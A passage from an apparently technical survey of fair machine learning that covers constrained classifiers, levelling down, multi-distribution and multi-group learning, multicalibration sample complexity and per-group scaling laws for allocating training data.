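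Under further assumptions about the population, and up to a constant, they prove that

excess error ≤ λ × margin + (error in label probabilities)^(1 + γ) + (λ × error in the group adjustment)^(1 + γ)

The accuracy loss is relative to the best classifier that meets the same limit. The multiplier λ, like t in the threshold formula, is the rate at which accuracy falls as the limit tightens. Aiming below the limit by the margin therefore lowers accuracy by about λ times the margin. For equal true positive rates, the margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of people with a positive outcome in each group.

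The guarantee holds only if the limit is at least twice the margin, which includes a very large constant. With a 10-point limit and 95% confidence, the guarantee would need data on about 57 million people with a positive outcome from each group. Hou and Zhang therefore used a much smaller margin in their experiments, one that the theorem does not cover. On the Adult data, with 16,000 records for training and 16,000 for the adjustment, the average gap stayed within every limit they tried, but the 95th percentile over 100 repetitions was about 6 points for a 4-point limit and 12 points for a 10-point limit. Sampling error in the test data may explain part of the excess, but these results do not show that the smaller margin provides the 95% guarantee.

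### Hiding group membership from the classifier

Some laws forbid classifiers from using a person's group in decisions, even if developers may use it in training. Hou and Zhang call such classifiers *group-blind* and those that use the group *group-aware*. For equal true positive rates, the multiplier λ is at most 1 for a group-aware classifier, however strict the limit, but it can grow in inverse proportion to the limit for a group-blind one. Each point of safety margin could then reduce a group-blind classifier's accuracy many times more under a 2-point limit than under a 20-point limit.

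A formula in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, helps explain why. For demographic parity, the best group-blind classifier adjusts the score of each possible label by an amount proportional to

1 − (probability of the group given the person's features / prevalence of the group)

and adds these adjustments over the groups. If the features reveal nothing about someone's group, the ratio is 1 and the adjustment is zero. The classifier can close the gap only by changing decisions for people whose features hint at their group, and weaker hints require larger adjustments. It must also estimate the group probabilities, which adds a source of error that a group-aware classifier avoids.

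Hou and Zhang prove that these losses of accuracy are unavoidable in the worst case. Their lower bound for group-blind classifiers matches their method's upper bound up to logarithmic factors, provided the limit is not much smaller than 1/√N, where N is now the total number of labelled examples. If the limit is too small relative to sampling error, then on some populations the excess error of any method with the guarantee stays above a fixed level. For group-aware classifiers, the bounds match only under an additional condition, and the exact loss from the margin remains a conjecture.

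One of their simulations, with 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for the adjustment, separates the two kinds of loss.

| Limit on the gap in true positive rates | Classifier | Best possible error | Error of the estimated rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | group-aware | 15.5% | 17.0% | 1.5 points |
| 8 points | group-aware | 16.1% | 18.3% | 2.2 points |
| 20 points | group-blind | 21.7% | 25.3% | 3.6 points |
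| 8 points | group-blind | 26.3% | 31.2% | 4.9 points |

Tightening the limit raised the group-blind classifier's error by 5.9 points, of which 4.6 would remain with unlimited data. On the Adult data, both kinds of classifier had an error of 15.1% with a 4-point limit, and loosening the limit to 10 points reduced it by only 0.1 points. Group-blindness can therefore increase error substantially, but it does not always do so.

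### The estimated fairness-accuracy frontier

Some developers must use one model for everyone and cannot adjust decisions by group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* studies this case for linear models and two groups, A and B, with squared error as the loss and the difference between the group risks as the measure of unfairness. The *frontier* consists of the models for which no alternative improves either group's risk or the gap without making another of these worse. Under mild conditions, each point on it minimises

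w × risk on A + (1 − w) × risk on B

for some weight w between 0 and 1. A planner chooses w, but a model estimated from data always has a weighted risk at least as high as that of the planner's ideal model.

If the groups have the same noise variance σ² and the same feature distribution, and the planner already knows how the features vary and correlate, the expected shortfall is roughly

d × σ² × (w²/n_A + (1 − w)²/n_B)

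where n_A and n_B are the numbers of records. If a planner with 1,000 records gives the groups equal weight, an even split minimises this shortfall. If the weights are 95% and 5%, a split of 950 and 50 does.

In general, the recommended plan takes more records from a group that has more weight, noisier outcomes or more widely spread features. This changes if the planner must also estimate the feature distributions from the same data. The best shared model depends on those distributions, and errors in estimating them matter more when the groups need very different models. This part of the error is smallest with equal samples, provided the features are similarly well behaved in both groups. In the paper's simulations, the best split moved from near the planner's weights towards equal samples as the groups' ideal models grew further apart.

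A planner can also compare many weights before choosing one. With high probability, both groups' risks are close to their ideal values for all weights at once, and the gap shrinks as one over the square root of each group's sample size. Part of the frontier is therefore unreliable if either group has too few records.

Each group's risk can change by more than the shortfall in the weighted risk. The ideal model minimises the weighted risk, so small estimation errors raise it only slightly, but they can shift risk from one group to the other. With a hundred times as much data, the shortfall becomes about a hundred times smaller, while the typical shift becomes only ten times smaller. In large samples, each group has a nearly even chance of a lower risk than under the ideal model, though both groups cannot have a lower risk at once.

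Estimation error does not necessarily raise risk more for the group with fewer records, because both groups share the same estimated model. If the feature distributions are known, the same error in the coefficients raises risk more, on average, for the group with more widely spread features. If the spread of every feature is 2.5 times as large in B as in A, B's expected increase in risk is 6.25 times A's, whatever the sample sizes.

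### Levelling down

A constraint that only requires equality does not ensure that the losses described so far help the worse-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use *levelling down* to mean closing a gap by making better-served groups, or every group, worse off. A cancer screening model that finds 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another could reach equality by missing more cancers in the first group. The lending correction in the previous section also levelled down, since it equalised the groups only by raising the majority's error.

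The most accurate fair rule can also level down, which means making the better-off group worse off. In the loan example with equally large groups, it cuts A's approval rate from 50% to 37.5%. Keeping A's rate at 50% and raising B's to match would increase the overall error by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.1, so a developer who maximises accuracy under the constraint will refuse loans to some members of A who would probably repay. Those refusals help B only if the lender has a fixed number of loans to give.

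Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found a severe case in an audit of prediction tasks based on US census data. Adjusting thresholds to achieve equalized odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. With positive and negative outcomes weighted equally, the loss was 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-served group. When the adjustment narrowed a race or sex gap, accuracy stayed within one point of the ERM model's in only 1.7% of cases.

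Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make the audiences of certain ads more representative. The system improved the compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, which reduced the number of people who saw ads for opportunities. Meta could meet the metrics without keeping the total number of views the same.

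The philosophical objection to levelling down is older than machine learning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites Derek Parfit's view that less inequality is not desirable if the only way to achieve it is to bring the better-off down to the level of the worse-off. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down does needless harm where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and that it fails to serve the disadvantaged groups that fairness methods are meant to help. They object to a loss for a better-served group only when it does nothing to make another group's gain possible. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) makes a related distinction, since a hospital with a fixed number of screening appointments can offer more to one group only by offering fewer to another.

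Defenders of fairness constraints can reply that the problem is requiring only equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a minimum rate for every group, such as detecting at least 80% of cancers. A developer can combine this minimum with a limit on the gap between groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which no group's risk may exceed its risk under the original model.

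The stricter version may make it impossible to close the gap. In the loan example, the unconstrained thresholds already give each group its lowest possible error, so changing them makes predictions less accurate for at least one group. Equal approval rates then require a lower floor. If the model is imperfectly trained, predictions for both groups can improve more.

A minimum accuracy for a group must also hold for people outside the sample. To show with 95% confidence that a model finds more than 80% of a group's cancers, a developer with 50 cancers from that group in the test set would need the model to find at least 45, or 90%. With 500 cancers, about 83% would be enough.

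## How many examples does it take to do well on every group at once?

A developer who wants a minimum level of accuracy for every group can work directly on the group with the highest error. No method can guarantee an error below what the class of models allows, so the useful questions are how much data it takes to get close to that level and how fast that amount grows with the number of groups.

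### Choosing which group to sample

In *multi-distribution learning*, the learner decides as it goes along which group to sample next. A hospital network, for example, might choose which clinic should label the next batch of scans. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, state the goal for k groups as

highest group risk of the learned model ≤ lowest worst-group risk in the class + ε

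The benchmark is the single rule in the class with the lowest worst-group error, so its error includes any that results from one shared rule fitting the groups poorly. A model can also meet the goal with far more error than necessary in groups that are easy to predict. If the lowest achievable error is 30% in one group and 5% in another, a model with 30% error in both meets the goal.

Learning each group separately takes about d/ε² examples per group for a class of VC dimension d, or kd/ε² in total for k groups. Awasthi and colleagues note that the total must grow at this rate in the worst case when someone else collected the data in advance. The best joint method takes about (d + k)/ε². With d = 100, k = 20 and ε = 5 percentage points, and ignoring constants and logarithms, separate learning takes 800,000 examples and the joint method takes 48,000, only 8,000 more than one group would need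 alone.

The saving is possible because the number of examples needed to test a fixed rule does not depend on d. Roughly, the d/ε² part of the joint rate covers finding good rules, and the k/ε² part covers testing them on every group.

### The game between a learner and an adversary

The joint methods treat learning as a game. The learner picks a rule, and an adversary picks weights for the groups to make the rule's weighted loss as high as possible. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, use these steps:

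1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Find the rule with the lowest weighted loss on the training data collected so far.
3. Test that rule on fresh examples from every group.
4. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × measured loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. To make a prediction, use a rule picked at random from all the rounds.

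If the step size η were 1, two equally weighted groups with losses of 10% and 30% would have weights of 45% and 55% in the next round. The actual step size is much smaller, so the weights change slowly.

The random mixture does well on the worst group for two reasons. First, the benchmark rule's loss is at or below the benchmark level on every group, and so on any weighted average of groups. The learner's rule in each round therefore has a weighted loss close to that level or below it. Second, the reweighting makes the weighted loss, averaged over rounds, nearly as high as if all the weight had been on the hardest group from the start. The mixture's loss on that group must then also be close to the benchmark. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) bounds the remaining difference by 2√(log k / T) after T rounds with k groups, for losses between 0 and 1. With 20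 groups, this bound falls below 0.05 after about 4,800 rounds.

So many rounds require a lot of data if each one uses new training examples. Awasthi and colleagues analyse an algorithm of this kind and find that it needs about d/ε⁴ + k/ε² examples. In the case above that is 16 million, far more than learning the groups separately would take. An earlier method by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao draws data from every group at the start to reduce the class to a finite list of representative rules. It needs about (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε examples, or 88,000 in the same case. At the 2023 Conference on Learning Theory, Awasthi and colleagues posed the open problem of whether any method could avoid both the d/ε⁴ term and the dk/ε term.

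Peng and, independently, Zhang and colleagues showed in December 2023 that it is possible. Zhang and colleagues reuse the training data and collect more only when some group's weight reaches twice its previously recorded maximum, so the size of the training set is proportional to the sum of the highest weights the groups reach. That sum could be as large as k if each group in turn held nearly all the weight, but they prove that it grows only logarithmically. A group's weight takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from about an eighth to a quarter. At most eight groups can hold an eighth of the weight at once, and the algorithm runs for only about 1/ε² rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, so few groups ever reach a quarter.

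Peng reduces the number of rounds instead. Fewer rounds are needed when a rule's losses on different groups are close together, so Peng's algorithm runs a coarser version of itself within each round to narrow their range. This lowers the number of examples needed from (d + k)/ε⁴ to (d + k)/ε³. Repeating the process lowers the exponent to 8/3 and then further towards 2. The final bound has an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of k/ε. Zhang and colleagues point out that Peng's algorithm takes exponential time even when ERM is easy, whereas theirs uses ordinary ERM runs.

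These theorems show how the number of examples required grows, but not how many records a project needs. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, run with its own constants, 95% confidence and the values of d, k and ε above, would draw about 28 trillion examples in the first round alone. A developer can run the same steps with far less data, but then the guarantee does not apply.

### Rounds of data collection

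In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) explain why it helps to look at some results before choosing which group to sample next. To illustrate their argument, suppose there are 100 groups, and data from one group don't help in learning the right predictions for another. One group takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each and 89 take 10 each, but nobody knows in advance which groups are hard.

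| Rounds of collection | Plan | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 from every group | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 from every group, then 1,000 from the one still not learned | 11,000 |
| 3 | 10 from every group, 100 from each of the 11 left, then 1,000 from the last | 3,100 |

Each round can take months if the labels are loan repayments or medical outcomes, so the number of rounds matters. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm uses on the order of log(k)/ε² rounds, or about 1,200 in the example with 20 groups. Haghtalab and colleagues reach the same sample complexity with about √k rounds, up to logarithmic factors, however small ε is. They give evidence that the number of rounds must grow as some power of k without a fundamentally different method.

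Fewer rounds are enough if one rule in the class is perfect for every group. The number of examples needed is then about dk/ε with one round, (d√k + k)/ε with three rounds, and (d + k)/ε with about log k rounds. For d = 100, k = 20 and ε = 5 percentage points, these come to 40,000, 9,300 and 2,400 examples. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that reaching the lowest figure requires about log k rounds.

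A developer with a fixed dataset has only one round. Group DRO is also designed to improve results for the worst-off group, but it does so by reweighting a fixed dataset, so it does not get this saving.

### Randomised predictions

The optimal algorithm picks a rule at random for each prediction, so two identical patients can get different answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a developer who wants one fixed rule from the class may again need about dk/ε² examples, even with adaptive sampling, so joint learning loses its advantage in the worst case.

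Picking one rule from the mixture and using it for everyone can leave one group with a high error. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, describe k groups and k rules, where each rule is wrong about everyone in one group and right about everyone else. With 20 groups, choosing a rule at random for each person gives every group an error of 5%, while using any single rule for everyone gives one group an error of 100%.

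In that example, a majority vote of the rules would be right about everyone. A vote is a fixed predictor, but it may lie outside the original class, so Zhang and colleagues' lower bound does not rule it out. Larsen and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no efficient algorithm can find a good fixed predictor in general. This holds even if ERM is easy and the learner knows each group's distribution exactly.

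The difficulty arises when people with the same features have different chances of a positive outcome in different groups. If those chances are the same, Larsen and colleagues can turn any randomised predictor into a fixed one with about k/ε² more examples. Their method makes one random choice for each possible set of features and keeps it. The resulting mistakes mostly average out within each group, and the method separately handles any set of features common enough for a single choice to matter. The chances can differ between groups only if the features leave out group membership, because otherwise people from different groups never have identical features.

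### Overlapping groups in one random sample

*Multi-group learning* starts from a single random sample of the population. The groups may overlap, as older patients and patients of a particular clinic do, and there may be too many to list. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, define the goal as

error within the group ≤ error of the best rule for that group + ε, for every group

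This goal is stricter than minimising the worst-group error, because even a group that is easy to predict must get predictions close to the best available for it. When groups overlap, the goal is harder to meet with a rule from the class. In one of Ardeshir and colleagues' examples, the only two rules are "always yes" and "always no", and the population has three equal parts.

| Part of the population | Share with a positive outcome |
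|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 1/2 |
| Both groups | 2/3 |
| Group 2 only | 0 |

"Always yes" is the best rule for group 1, with an error of 42%, and "always no" is the best for group 2, with an error of 33%. A predictor that predicts yes for everyone in group 1 and no for everyone else still has an error of 42% in group 1, but only 17% in group 2. Multi-group methods combine simpler rules in this way.

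Excess error on each group shrinks at the same rates as in ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor. It is proportional to one over the square root of the group's number of training examples in general, and to one over that number if every group has a perfect rule. For example, if the term for the complexity of the rules and groups is 10 and we ignore constants, the excess error with 500 examples from a group is about 14 percentage points in general and 2 points if every group has a perfect rule. With 5,000 examples, these fall to about 4.5 and 0.2 points.

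Ardeshir and colleagues obtain the faster rate for infinite families of groups by applying ERM to a larger class, which contains every function that agrees, within each group, with some rule from the original class. This larger class can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally make ERM unreliable. ERM works here because the guarantee applies to each group separately, and within any group the functions are no more complex than the original rules.

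The faster rate applies only when the features determine the outcome exactly, which is rarely true of real outcomes such as loan defaults or deaths in hospital. Finding a suitable function is also NP-hard, even with a manageable number of groups and a simple original class. Ardeshir and colleagues suggest training one rule per group and combining the rules, which is efficient if the groups are few enough to list.

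### What the guarantees promise small groups

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that can access the rules and groups only through an *ERM oracle*, a procedure that returns the best fit to any weighted dataset. Most developers are in this position, since they can train a model but cannot enumerate every possible one. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_H is the VC dimension of the rules and d_G is that of the groups. He proves a matching lower bound that holds even for learners with unlimited computing power, so relying on the oracle does not increase the amount of data needed.

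In this result, however, ε limits a weighted error:

group's share of the population × excess error within the group ≤ ε

As with a guarantee on the population average, an ε of 1 point allows a group that makes up 5% of the population to do 20 points worse than under its own best rule, and gives a 1% group no protection. The same algorithm needs about (d_G + d_H)/(γ²ε²) examples to keep the excess error within ε inside every group whose share is at least γ.

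Okoroafor reduces the number of examples needed when groups do not overlap too much. If each person belongs to at most k groups and the developer can list the groups, the requirement is about (d_H + log k)/(γε²). For example, when groups are defined by combinations of age band, sex and ethnicity, each person belongs to eight, from the whole population down to the people who share all three attributes. The table applies the results to groups with at least 5% of the population, an excess error of at most 5 points, d_H = 100, d_G = 4 and k = 8, ignoring constants and most logarithms.

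| Setting | Order of growth | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect rule for each group (Ardeshir and colleagues) | (d_G + d_H)/(γε) | 42,000 |
| General case, at most k groups per person (Okoroafor) | (d_H + log k)/(γε²) | 820,000 |
| General case, any overlap (Okoroafor) | (d_G + d_H)/(γ²ε²) | 17 million |

The middle figure is close to the 800,000 examples needed if only one 5% group mattered, since 40,000 of them would come from that group. The matching lower bound applies to the weighted error, so it does not show that the last figure is unavoidable. Okoroafor also reports that an older algorithm by Tosh and Hsu adapts to the size of each group, but only for finite classes and only by keeping a weight for every pair of a group and a rule.

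The algorithm for limited overlap lists the groups in a reference sample, keeps those that appear often and trains one rule for each. It then processes fresh examples one at a time. For each person, it considers only the rules for groups that contain that person and picks one to make the prediction, with probability proportional to its weight. Each of these rules then gains weight if it does better than their weighted average and loses weight if it does worse. The final predictor averages over all these steps.

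When groups can overlap without limit, the algorithm plays a game much like the one in multi-distribution learning, except that the adversary looks for both a group and a rule that would serve that group better. The oracle must search for both at once, which isn't necessary when overlap is limited. Okoroafor proves that finding the best pair can be NP-hard even if finding the best rule and finding the best group are each easy.

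### Multicalibration

The guarantees so far concern yes-or-no predictions, but many systems output a risk score. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 30% of people with a score of 30% have the outcome. A score can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated within groups. If a quarter of the patients with a 30% score are older people with a true rate of 45%, and the rest are younger people with a true rate of 25%, the average rate is still 30%.

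*Multicalibration* requires the predicted and actual averages to match for every combination of group and score. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error for each group by adding up, over all scores v,

| average over the population of [in the group] × [score is v] × (v − outcome) |

and then takes the highest total over the groups. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so this error is also weighted by group size. If every patient in the example had a score of 30%, the older quarter's error would be 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 points. If older people made up only 5% of the patients, a gap of 15 points between their scores and outcomes would count as 0.75 points.

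Calibration alone requires little data, because giving everyone the average outcome as a score is enough. Estimating that average to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. For an error of 5 points, the two rates give 400 and 8,000 examples, ignoring constants. The first multicalibration algorithm, from 2018, had a rate of 1/ε⁷, which gives over a billion examples for the same error.

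The requirement is higher because the learner must be right at many scores separately. The hardest case in the proof has about 1/ε types of people, with the average outcome rising in small steps from one type to the next. The groups are chosen so that the learner can't save data by giving neighbouring types the same score. Combinations of these groups can approximate any division of the types into those below a cut-off and those above it, so if a shared score is too high for the lower types and too low for the higher ones, at least one group will show an error. The learner must therefore estimate the average outcome of nearly every type to within about ε. For an error of 5 points, that means 20 types with about 400 examples each, or 8,000 in total.

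The extra factor disappears if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. With three groups, for example, there are at most eight combinations of memberships, and a model can score each person by the average outcome in their combination. This takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, but the number of combinations can double with each added group.

### Computing and checking multicalibrated scores

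The 1/ε³ rate comes from algorithms that go through all the groups one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, October 2026) studies families of groups with VC dimension d that are too large to go through this way. A learner with unlimited computing power needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples, a rate that Okoroafor credits to Noarov and Roth. Okoroafor's own algorithm uses an ERM oracle and needs about d/ε³. For d = 100 and ε = 5 percentage points, the first rate gives 48,000 examples and the second gives 800,000.

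Okoroafor proves that this difference is unavoidable when d lies between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε. In that range, any learner that uses only a reasonable number of oracle calls needs about d/ε³ examples. In multi-group learning, the same restriction on access did not increase the number of examples needed.

Checking someone else's scores can be computationally harder than learning good ones. For a model with 20 possible scores and d = 100, Okoroafor's method estimates the multicalibration error from about 48,000 examples, ignoring constants. But it runs the oracle once for every pattern of over- and underprediction across the scores, which takes 2²⁰ (about a million) runs, and each additional score doubles that number. Okoroafor shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general.

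An auditor can use a stricter measure, *swap multicalibration*, by looking for the worst group separately at each score. Estimating it takes only 40 oracle runs in this example, because the auditor no longer has to consider the scores together, but the number of examples needed rises to about 800,000. Okoroafor also proves that learning scores that meet this stricter standard takes about d/ε³ examples, even with unlimited computing power.

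A hospital planning its beds may want to predict more than each patient's average length of stay, such as the variability around it and the chance of a very long stay. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of examples needed for k such linked quantities, with k at least 2, grows as 1/ε^(k+2), where ε is the error. For an error of 5 points, predicting the mean and variance together requires about 160,000 examples, and adding skewness, a measure of how lopsided the outcomes are, raises this to 3.2 million. The number rises because the predictions must be right for every combination of values. With 20 levels per quantity, there are 400 combinations for two quantities and 8,000 for three.

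Predicting only the variance would take fewer cells, but sometimes no model can do this and be multicalibrated. Suppose half the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The variance within each half is zero, so a multicalibrated model must predict zero for both. But then every patient has the same prediction, and the variance across all patients is 1/4, so the model is not calibrated for the population as a whole. If the model also predicts the mean, the two halves fall into different cells and the contradiction goes away.

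## How does a group's error fall as its own data and other groups' data grow?

The sample sizes in the previous sections come from worst-case theorems, so they usually overstate what a particular task needs. A developer who already has some data can instead train on subsets of different sizes and record each group's error, then fit a curve to the results to forecast how the errors would change with more data.

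### What more examples can shrink

Chen and colleagues start from their split of each group's error into noise, bias and variance. They define these parts for people with given features by imagining a model trained on many different training sets of the same size. The *main prediction* is the label that most of the resulting models give. When error is measured by counting mistakes, bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best possible one and 0 otherwise. Variance is the share of models whose label differs from the main prediction.

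More examples reduce variance, but not always error. Variance adds to error where the main prediction, the one that most training sets lead to, is right, but it can lower error where that prediction is wrong, because models that disagree with it may be right. Suppose an outcome has no noise, and 60% of training sets produce a model that misclassifies a certain type of applicant. The average error for those applicants is 60%. If more data make all the models agree without changing the main prediction, the error rises to 100%. A group that a shared model fits badly may therefore gain little from more data until the developer changes the model.

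Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error on both only if it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model.

They describe each group's learning curve with a power law:

group error ≈ a × (group's training records)^(−b) + floor

The error floor consists of noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data. If b is 0.5, quadrupling the number of records halves the part of the error above the floor. The forecast gap between two groups is the difference between their curves, and it can widen with more data if the better-served group's error has further to fall.

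### Income, intensive care and book reviews

On the census income data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. With the full training set the gap was 6 percentage points, and the fitted curves forecast a gap of about 4 points with unlimited data. False positive rates were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, a gap of 7.8 points. The forecast with unlimited data was about 8 points, so adding more people from the same population would barely change this gap. The forecast for false negatives is less certain because the measured gap has a margin of error of about 7 points.

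Chen and colleagues also looked for subgroups where better features might help. Among executives and managers, who were 12% of the sample, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in other occupations, where it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help more than adding records.

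In the intensive care data, errors fell for all five ethnic groups as the training set grew, then appeared to level off. Some of the differences between groups shrank. Among cancer patients, however, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "other", and the learning curves suggested that more records would not help. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting laboratory results and more detailed histories for cancer patients.

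Chen and colleagues' third task was to predict the star rating of a book from the text of its review. The data contained 13,244 reviews, 82% of which were for books by men. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The floors of the fitted curves were almost identical, at 0.0011 and 0.0013, so they attribute the gap to bias and variance instead of noise. Floors this low imply that unlimited data would allow almost perfect predictions of star ratings, which is hard to believe. In a synthetic test where they knew the true noise, curves fitted to small samples also gave poor estimates of the floor.

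They then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. With linear regression, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. Chen and colleagues conclude that targeted sampling might eliminate the gap. The experiment supports the view that a group's own records matter, but it is weaker evidence that collecting more of them helps. At its largest, the training set held about as many reviews of women's books as the original training set, so the improvement over the original model must come from having fewer reviews of men's books, changing the model, or both.

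Other work also suggests that variance explains many measured gaps. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports that error rates on the usual benchmark tasks are rarely unfair once developers reduce the arbitrariness caused by the choice of training sample.

### A law with two sample sizes

In the income and intensive care experiments, all groups' data grew together. If women are always a third of the training set, a curve based on the number of women looks the same as one based on the total, so it does not show whose records reduced the error. Rolf and colleagues therefore propose a law with a separate term for each:

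risk of group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, and n is the total number from all groups. A record from the group reduces the first and second terms, while a record from another group reduces only the second. The last term, δ_g, is the risk that remains however much data is added.

A linear model shows where the terms come from. Suppose an outcome depends on d features in the same way in both groups, but one group's outcomes are higher by a constant amount. The groups then share their slopes and differ in their intercepts. If the noise has variance s² and the developer fits the model by least squares, the expected squared error for group g is roughly

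s² × (1 + 1/n_g + d/n)

The 1 represents the noise in the new outcome. Estimating the intercept is like estimating an average from the group's own n_g records, which adds s²/n_g. All n records help estimate the d slopes, and each slope adds about s²/n. In the general law, p and q are both 1, σ_g² and δ_g are both s², and τ_g² is about d × s².

With 20 features and 1,000 records, of which 50 come from the minority, estimation adds 1/50 + 20/1,000 = 4.0% to the minority's error. Adding 1,000 majority records would reduce this to 3.0%, and adding 50 minority records instead would reduce it to 2.9%. Majority records alone could never bring it below 2%, because they do not help to estimate the minority's intercept.

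At one extreme, the developer trains a separate model for each group, so other groups' data have no effect and τ_g is zero. At the other, group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, so all records are equally useful and σ_g is zero.

### The allocation that minimises population risk

Suppose a developer can collect n records and choose how many come from each group. With n fixed, the second term and the floor are the same for every split. Only the first term matters, weighted by each group's prevalence:

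sum over groups of: prevalence × σ_g² × (share × n)^(−p)

At the best split, the last record from each group must reduce this sum by the same amount. Otherwise the developer could lower the sum by swapping a record from one group for a record from another. The reduction from one more record is proportional to prevalence × σ_g² × share^(−(p + 1)). Setting these amounts equal gives

share of group g ∝ (prevalence × σ_g²)^(1/(p + 1))

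If p is 1 and σ_g is the same for all groups, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the prevalences. A minority of 10% should therefore supply 25% of the data, because the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are in a ratio of 1 to 3. The table shows the effect for 1,000 records with σ_g² = 10.

| Minority's share of the data | First term, minority | First term, majority | Population average |
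|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 points | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 25% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Over-representing the minority lowers the average risk because each added record helps a group less as its data grows. When the split matches the population, one more minority record reduces the minority's risk 81 times as much as one more majority record reduces the majority's. The minority counts for a ninth as much in the average, so the minority record still lowers the average nine times as much. An even split gives the same average as a proportional one but cuts the minority's estimation error to a fifth.

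The best share depends on the other parameters. It falls from 25% to 19% when p is 0.5 instead of 1. With p = 1, it rises to 40% if the minority's σ_g² is four times the majority's, and drops to 10%, the minority's prevalence, only if the minority's σ_g² is a ninth of the majority's. For any number of groups with equal σ_g, Rolf and colleagues prove that a group of average or below-average prevalence should make up at least as large a share of the training data as it does of the population. They see this as evidence against the idea that a dataset can have a small minority share because the minority contributes little to population risk.

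The argument relies on the model having a separate part to learn for each group, such as an intercept. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, a single linear model with no group-specific part is used for everyone, and in the simplest case the best share of the training data for each group equals the group's weight. The minority's data then affect the shared model only in proportion to the group's weight, so the sum to minimise contains weight²/n_g instead of weight/n_g. Whether over-representing a minority lowers the average error can therefore depend on whether the model can treat the groups differently.

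### Fits on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets:

- CIFAR-4, a set of photographs in which the task is to tell birds and planes from horses and cars, with animals and vehicles as the groups
- ISIC, skin lesion images labelled benign or malignant, grouped by whether the patient is at least 55
- Goodreads, book reviews with star ratings, grouped into history and fantasy
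- Mooc, records of online courses, where the task is to predict who earns a certificate and the groups are people with and without more than secondary education
- Adult, the census income data, grouped by sex.

They used neural networks for the images, logistic regression for the reviews and random forests for the other two.

To separate the two terms, they varied the total size and the split independently. They first fixed the total at the size of the smaller group's training data, between 3,897 and 50,000 records, and tried 25 splits, from all of one group to all of the other. They then added 99 combinations with different totals and ratios. They trained a model on each of ten random draws of every combination, for a total of 1,240 models per dataset. When fitting the results, they let the exponents differ by group and excluded groups below a minimum size, which ranged from 50 records on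 Mooc and Adult to 2,500 on Goodreads.

| Dataset and group | Own-group term | Total-data term | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4, animals | 1.9 × n_g^(−0.47) | about 0 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-4, vehicles | 1.6 × n_g^(−0.54) | about 0 | 0.001 |
| ISIC, 55 and over | 0.61 × n_g^(−0.20) | about 0 | about 0 |
| ISIC, under 55 | 0.26 × n_g^(−0.13) | 0.61 × n^(−0.30) | about 0 |
| Goodreads, history | 0.16 × n_g^(−0.074) | 2.5 × n^(−0.37) | 0.41 |
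| Goodreads, fantasy | 0.62 × n_g^(−0.020) | 3.1 × n^(−0.39) | about 0 |
| Mooc, secondary or less | 0.080 × n_g^(−0.14) | 0.73 × n^(−0.63) | about 0 |
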